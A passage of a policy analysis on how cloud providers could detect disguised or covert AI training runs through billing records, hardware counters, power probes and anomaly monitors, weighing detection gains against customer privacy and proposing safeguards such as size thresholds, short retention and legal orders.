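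The case is good evidence that a provider can act against a powerful customer without reading its data, but weaker evidence that a provider can find a violation from account records. Microsoft began its review only after the article, and Smith acknowledged that the newspaper had sources with information Microsoft could not get because of its privacy commitments. A storage bill looks much the same whether the files are intercepted calls or weather data. Account records should work better for detecting large training runs, because a threshold restricts the amount of computing, which those records show.

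Some rights groups thought Microsoft had done too little. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) describes a letter in which the group, Amnesty International, Access Now and others urged the company to suspend all business that contributed to abuses by Israeli government bodies. Groups that object to surveillance can therefore still want providers to act against some customers.

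### What closer measurements add

Hardware counters allow much better detection than invoices alone, with almost no added intrusion. Using them, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier recognized training with 98.2% accuracy, and it caught at least 90% of the disguised training in 15 of 20 families of disguise that were new to it. These results hold only if the counter readings are genuine.

Kernel-level profiling slows workloads far more, and nobody has shown that it detects training any better. *Wave* (Xu, Gong et al., 2026) used it to check which model a GPU is running. According to Rahman and Tajdari, the method read 24 counters for each kernel and identified types of inference with 87% to 93% accuracy, but added 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-minute job would take 13 to 54 minutes. These accuracy figures are not directly comparable with the 98.2%, because *Wave* distinguished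 types of inference and did not try to detect training.

Profiling can also test whether a model is as large as someone claims. The researchers' published code, sept-usc's *Wave*, includes tests that set the claimed limit on a model's size 25% above or below the true size and check whether the program detects when the claim is false. A customer paying for a large model could use such a check to catch a seller who substitutes a smaller one, and a regulator could use it to enforce a size limit. But the check works because the arithmetic in each kernel depends on the model's width and number of layers, so whoever runs it comes close to learning the model's design.

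A provider could limit profiling to a sample of the work. For the company with 1,000 H200 chips, profiling one-thousandth of the work would add roughly $145,000 to $640,000 (1.2% to 5.3%) to a 90-day bill of $12.1 million. Sampling would do little to protect the customer's secrets, because the model's design is the same in every sample.

An outside probe measures power at a point the customer's software cannot reach. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 open language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. Counters did about as well in Rahman and Tajdari's tests, so a probe adds little if the customer's counters are genuine.

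The probe is more useful against a customer who disguises training. Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of training under four kinds of disguise, then tested a classifier on each disguise after showing it the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but between 48% and 88% under the fourth, in which the job trained only a small part of the model. An extra rule based on the brief dip in power at each parameter update raised this to at least 98%. The researchers added the rule to catch that particular disguise, so the lower figures better indicate how a detector would perform against an unfamiliar one.

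The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%. The same slowdown on a large cluster would add about $200 million to $1.2 billion to the cost of a run of 10²⁶ operations, which would normally be $520 million.

The researchers took 10 million samples a second, but accuracy hardly changed when they kept only one sample in 256, or about 39,000 a second. A regulator could therefore use a slower probe, which would expose less. At 16 bits per sample, the slower probe's output could still carry about 60 times as much information as the text a busy chatbot chip writes, so it would not protect users as one-second counter readings do. Someone would also have to install the probes, guard them and probably keep inspectors on site.

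### Why a power meter cannot measure hidden work

Gargiulo and Kulp asked what kind of work a chip was doing. A treaty or a reporting threshold may also depend on how much it did, which is harder to judge from power. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, considered an auditor who knows what work an operator has declared and reads a meter that nobody can falsify. The energy the meter records is

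E = r₁ × C₁ + r₂ × C₂ + E₀

where C₁ is the number of declared operations, C₂ is the number of hidden ones, r₁ and r₂ are the energy each kind of operation takes, and E₀ is what the machine uses for everything else, such as idling. The auditor knows E and C₁ and wants to find C₂.

However, r₁ and r₂ vary. On an NVIDIA A100, an older data-center GPU, a declared operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule, depending largely on the numbers the chip was multiplying. A hidden operation could use as little as 0.51. An operator whose declared work used energy at the low end of the range could therefore let the auditor assume that it used energy at the high end. The difference would be enough to power about two hidden operations for each declared one.

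In the worst case, the declared work keeps a chip busy 42% of the time, and hidden work could fill the other 58% without the meter detecting it. If the hidden work used 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast as the declared 16-bit ones, it would amount to 1.16 times what the chip could do in the whole period at 16 bits. This is an upper limit that a real operator might not reach, but the researchers built runs that hid 0.41 of a chip's capacity while drawing no more energy than an honest run could.

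An auditor who reruns the declared work and measures the energy it takes can lower the worst case from 1.16 to 0.34, but only if they know the chip's clock speed, which affects its voltage and so the energy per operation. No method of reading the clock from outside is ready to deploy, and without one the worst case stays near 1. Kimpson and colleagues reached 0.059 only by adding assumptions about what the hidden work was and how much power the idle chip drew. Their measurements came from one type of GPU and used its built-in energy counter instead of an outside meter.

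These limits matter less for a cloud provider than for a treaty inspector, because the provider's billing records already cap the total compute a customer could have used. In the worst case, a meter can't lower that cap once declared work fills more than 42% of the time. A meter is better at recognizing training than at measuring how much of it took place.

### Learning what a customer normally does

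A classifier has to learn what training looks like, including disguised training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead built a monitor using only recordings of the current that an H200 drew during permitted work, in this case answering questions and idling. The monitor raised an alarm when the current looked different.

It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, whether disguised or not. In a continuous test it caught all 188 training episodes he had hidden in ordinary inference, typically three seconds after the first training step. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If that rate held on every chip, the company with 1,000 chips would set off more than 100 false alarms an hour, so a provider would have to combine alarms from many chips before acting on them.

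The monitor needs a good recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which an inspector would soon notice. When the recording included some training, the monitor could miss hidden training without raising any alarm on permitted work. Testing the monitor with a known training job exposed some of these silent failures but not all.

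This approach would suit a data center that does the same few things every day, but it would work badly for a typical cloud customer, because every new kind of lawful work would look suspicious until someone recorded it. The provider would also have to store a detailed profile of the customer's normal business. Kimpson used a small model with 168 million parameters on one GPU, and did not test the approach against an operator who adapted to the monitor.

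The last level is direct access to code and data. An inspector who could read everything on a machine should be able to recognize training there, but nobody seems to have measured how often inspectors would succeed. Cankaya and colleagues propose a less intrusive version, a secure facility where computers would check selected records.

| Level of access | Best evidence on detection | What it can expose | Running cost |
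|---|---|---|---|
| Account and billing records | Confirmed a newspaper's report at Microsoft; cap the total computing | Who rented what, and when | Very low, since providers already keep them |
| Hardware counters | 98.2% accuracy at recognizing training | Timing of runs; probably the choice among known models | No measurable slowdown |
| Kernel-level profiles | 87–93% accuracy at telling types of inference apart | Model size and design; with preparation, much of users' text | Work takes 13 to 54 times as long while profiled |
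| Outside power probes | 97% accuracy; all 188 hidden episodes in one test | Model design; possibly some of users' text | Sensors, guards and inspectors |
| Code and data | No published detection rate | Everything, including users' words | Skilled reviewers, or repeating part of the work |

### When a further level is worth having

A further level of access is worth having if the harm it is likely to prevent is greater than the exposure it adds:

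p × g × H > N × e

Here p is the chance that the covered customers include a workload worth catching, g is the increase in the chance of catching it, and H is the harm avoided by catching it. N is the number of customers covered, and e is the average added exposure per customer. Nobody has reliable figures for most of these, so the numbers below are assumptions to illustrate the rule.

Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a covered customer secretly trains a forbidden model, and that catching it would avoid $1 billion in harm. Suppose also that billing records alone would catch it half the time, and that adding hardware counters would raise that to 95%. Adding the counters would then avoid an average of 0.02 × 0.45 × $1 billion, or $9 million, in harm a year.

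Now suppose customers declare whether they train models, and the provider investigates those who declare only inference but appear to be training. Suppose also that the provider wrongly escalates from coarse data to a more intrusive inspection for 3% of covered customers a year. That is the false-positive rate Rahman and Tajdari measured for 30-second windows, and the rate over a whole year could be quite different. If routine monitoring costs each customer $1,000 in exposed information and a wrongful inspection costs $1 million, the average cost is $31,000 per customer.

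| Customers covered | Lawful customers facing escalation | Total exposure | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | $3.1 million | $9 million |
| 10,000 | 300 | $310 million | $9 million |

The harm avoided is the same in both rows because a customer able to train a frontier model would almost certainly be among the largest 100. On these assumptions, reading counters is worthwhile for up to about 290 customers.

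Adding outside probes for the 100 largest customers might raise the chance of detection from 95% to 98%. That would avoid a further $600,000 of harm a year, or $6,000 per customer, which would hardly cover the cost of installing and guarding the probes. If customers can falsify their counters, as those who rent whole machines often can, the counters would be no help beyond the billing records. The probes would then raise detection from 50% to 98% and avoid $9.6 million of harm a year.

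The level of access a provider uses should therefore depend on who controls the machine. Billing records and counters are enough for large customers whose counters the provider can trust. Probes, or signed readings once chips can supply them, make sense only for the few very large customers who control their own software. Providers should examine profiles and content only after escalation, when there is a specific reason to suspect a particular customer.

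The size threshold matters as much as the choice of measurement, because it sets N. The threshold in the US export rule of November 2026 equals about 760 H200 chips, or 758 of the older H100s at the speed listed in Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 Specs*. That is far more chips than a freelancer or small firm would rent, and far fewer than a frontier training run needs.

### Runs divided among providers

A customer can stay below a threshold by dividing its work among providers. If a developer spread the about 13,000 H200 chips needed for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations evenly over 20 providers, each would see a customer with about 650 chips, below the export threshold. Training across separate sites is slower and harder to manage, but a developer determined to avoid attention might accept that.

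Rahman and Tajdari point out that catching such a run depends on every provider classifying its own workloads reliably. Somebody also has to add up the results, which the export rule does only in part. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule counts data centers together if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two unconnected providers that each rented 400 H100s to the same Chinese company could both stay under the threshold if they had no other Chinese customers. If the company linked the two clusters for one training run, they might count as a single site, but both providers might be unaware of the link.

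Finding a divided run would therefore require competitors to pool customer records. Google, Microsoft and Amazon would each contribute a list of their large AI customers and the number of chips each customer rents. Each company would learn which customers to pursue and how much capacity its rivals had sold, and the exchange could raise antitrust concerns. The pool would also have to include smaller customers, since a run divided 20 ways appears as rentals one-twentieth the size. Including them raises N, the number of customers covered, and therefore the number of false flags.

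A government agency or an independent clearinghouse could hold the records so that competitors never saw them. Providers might also submit coded customer identities and learn only that a customer appeared elsewhere, but this would miss a developer using several shell companies. Either arrangement would be safer for customers than direct sharing, though a central pool would still attract thieves.

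The Microsoft case is an example of monitoring without a pool. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* quotes *The Guardian*'s report that the unit appeared to have moved its recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the newspaper's request for comment. Microsoft could close the accounts but could not tell from its records what the customer did elsewhere.

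### Safeguards before escalation

A size threshold protects the most people with the fewest drawbacks, because the provider collects nothing extra about anyone below it. Short retention protects the customers above it. The detectors can work on five seconds of readings, so a provider could delete ordinary readings within minutes and keep only those from flagged periods, which would give the customer evidence to contest. Kimpson's method would still require a stored recording of the customer's normal work, which is a reason to prefer a general classifier for commercial customers.

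Requiring a legal order before escalation would prevent most unjustified inspections, as long as a flag alone was not enough to get one. In the example with 100 covered customers, the provider would wrongly flag three customers a year and correctly flag one about every 50 years, so only about one flag in 160 would be right. A judge who knew this could not reasonably treat a flag alone as probable cause. The agency would also need, for example, a declaration that contradicted the billing records or evidence that the account had a hidden owner.

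Notifying the customer is an easy way to clear up mistakes. A company whose unusual inference work set off the classifier could explain it, or offer a signed statement from a sealed machine, before anyone looked at its code. Microsoft discussed its decision with the Israeli ministry. But a guilty customer could use the warning to move, as the intelligence unit reportedly did after the newspaper article, and a developer could copy a half-trained model to another provider. The provider could preserve the flagged readings before notifying the customer, and a judge could approve a short delay of the notice in serious cases.

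Independent auditors could check that the provider deletes readings on time, count how many lawful customers it escalates and publish the figures. They should also test whether the monitor works, because one that has stopped working still exposes customers without any benefit. Anyone who counted only false alarms would mistake Kimpson's silent failures for success, and a single test with ordinary training would not reveal all of them.

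### What the rule cannot settle

Critics of monitoring can reject the calculation because it puts a price on exposure. The $1 million in the example is a guess about a company's commercial loss. It leaves out the company's users, who never agreed to the monitoring and may never learn that an inspector saw what they wrote. If a dissident stops using a service out of fear, that harm is very hard to express in dollars. Critics can also doubt that N will stay at 100, since cash reporting by American banks outgrew its original limits. Once the software exists, adding another customer costs the provider and the regulator almost nothing, while the customer bears the exposure.

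Supporters can reply that the example greatly understates the harm. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that computing power on this scale could support more effective weapons of mass destruction and cyber-espionage. Someone who has finished training a model can copy it, and closing the cloud account would not destroy the copies, so a late discovery might be worth very little. This is a good reason to act quickly, but it does not always require more intrusive data. A provider that checked billing records once a month might not notice a 48-day training run until it was more than half finished. Checking the same records daily would fix that without exposing anything new.

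If avoiding the harm is worth $1 trillion instead of $1 billion, the same arithmetic justifies reading the counters of 290,000 customers. Someone who fears a catastrophe can use the rule to defend monitoring almost everyone, and telemetry cannot show whether the fear is reasonable. The rule does limit monitoring where a further level of access adds no detection, because the left side is then zero however large the harm. For example, it would not justify profiling a customer's kernels just to find training that genuine counters already reveal.
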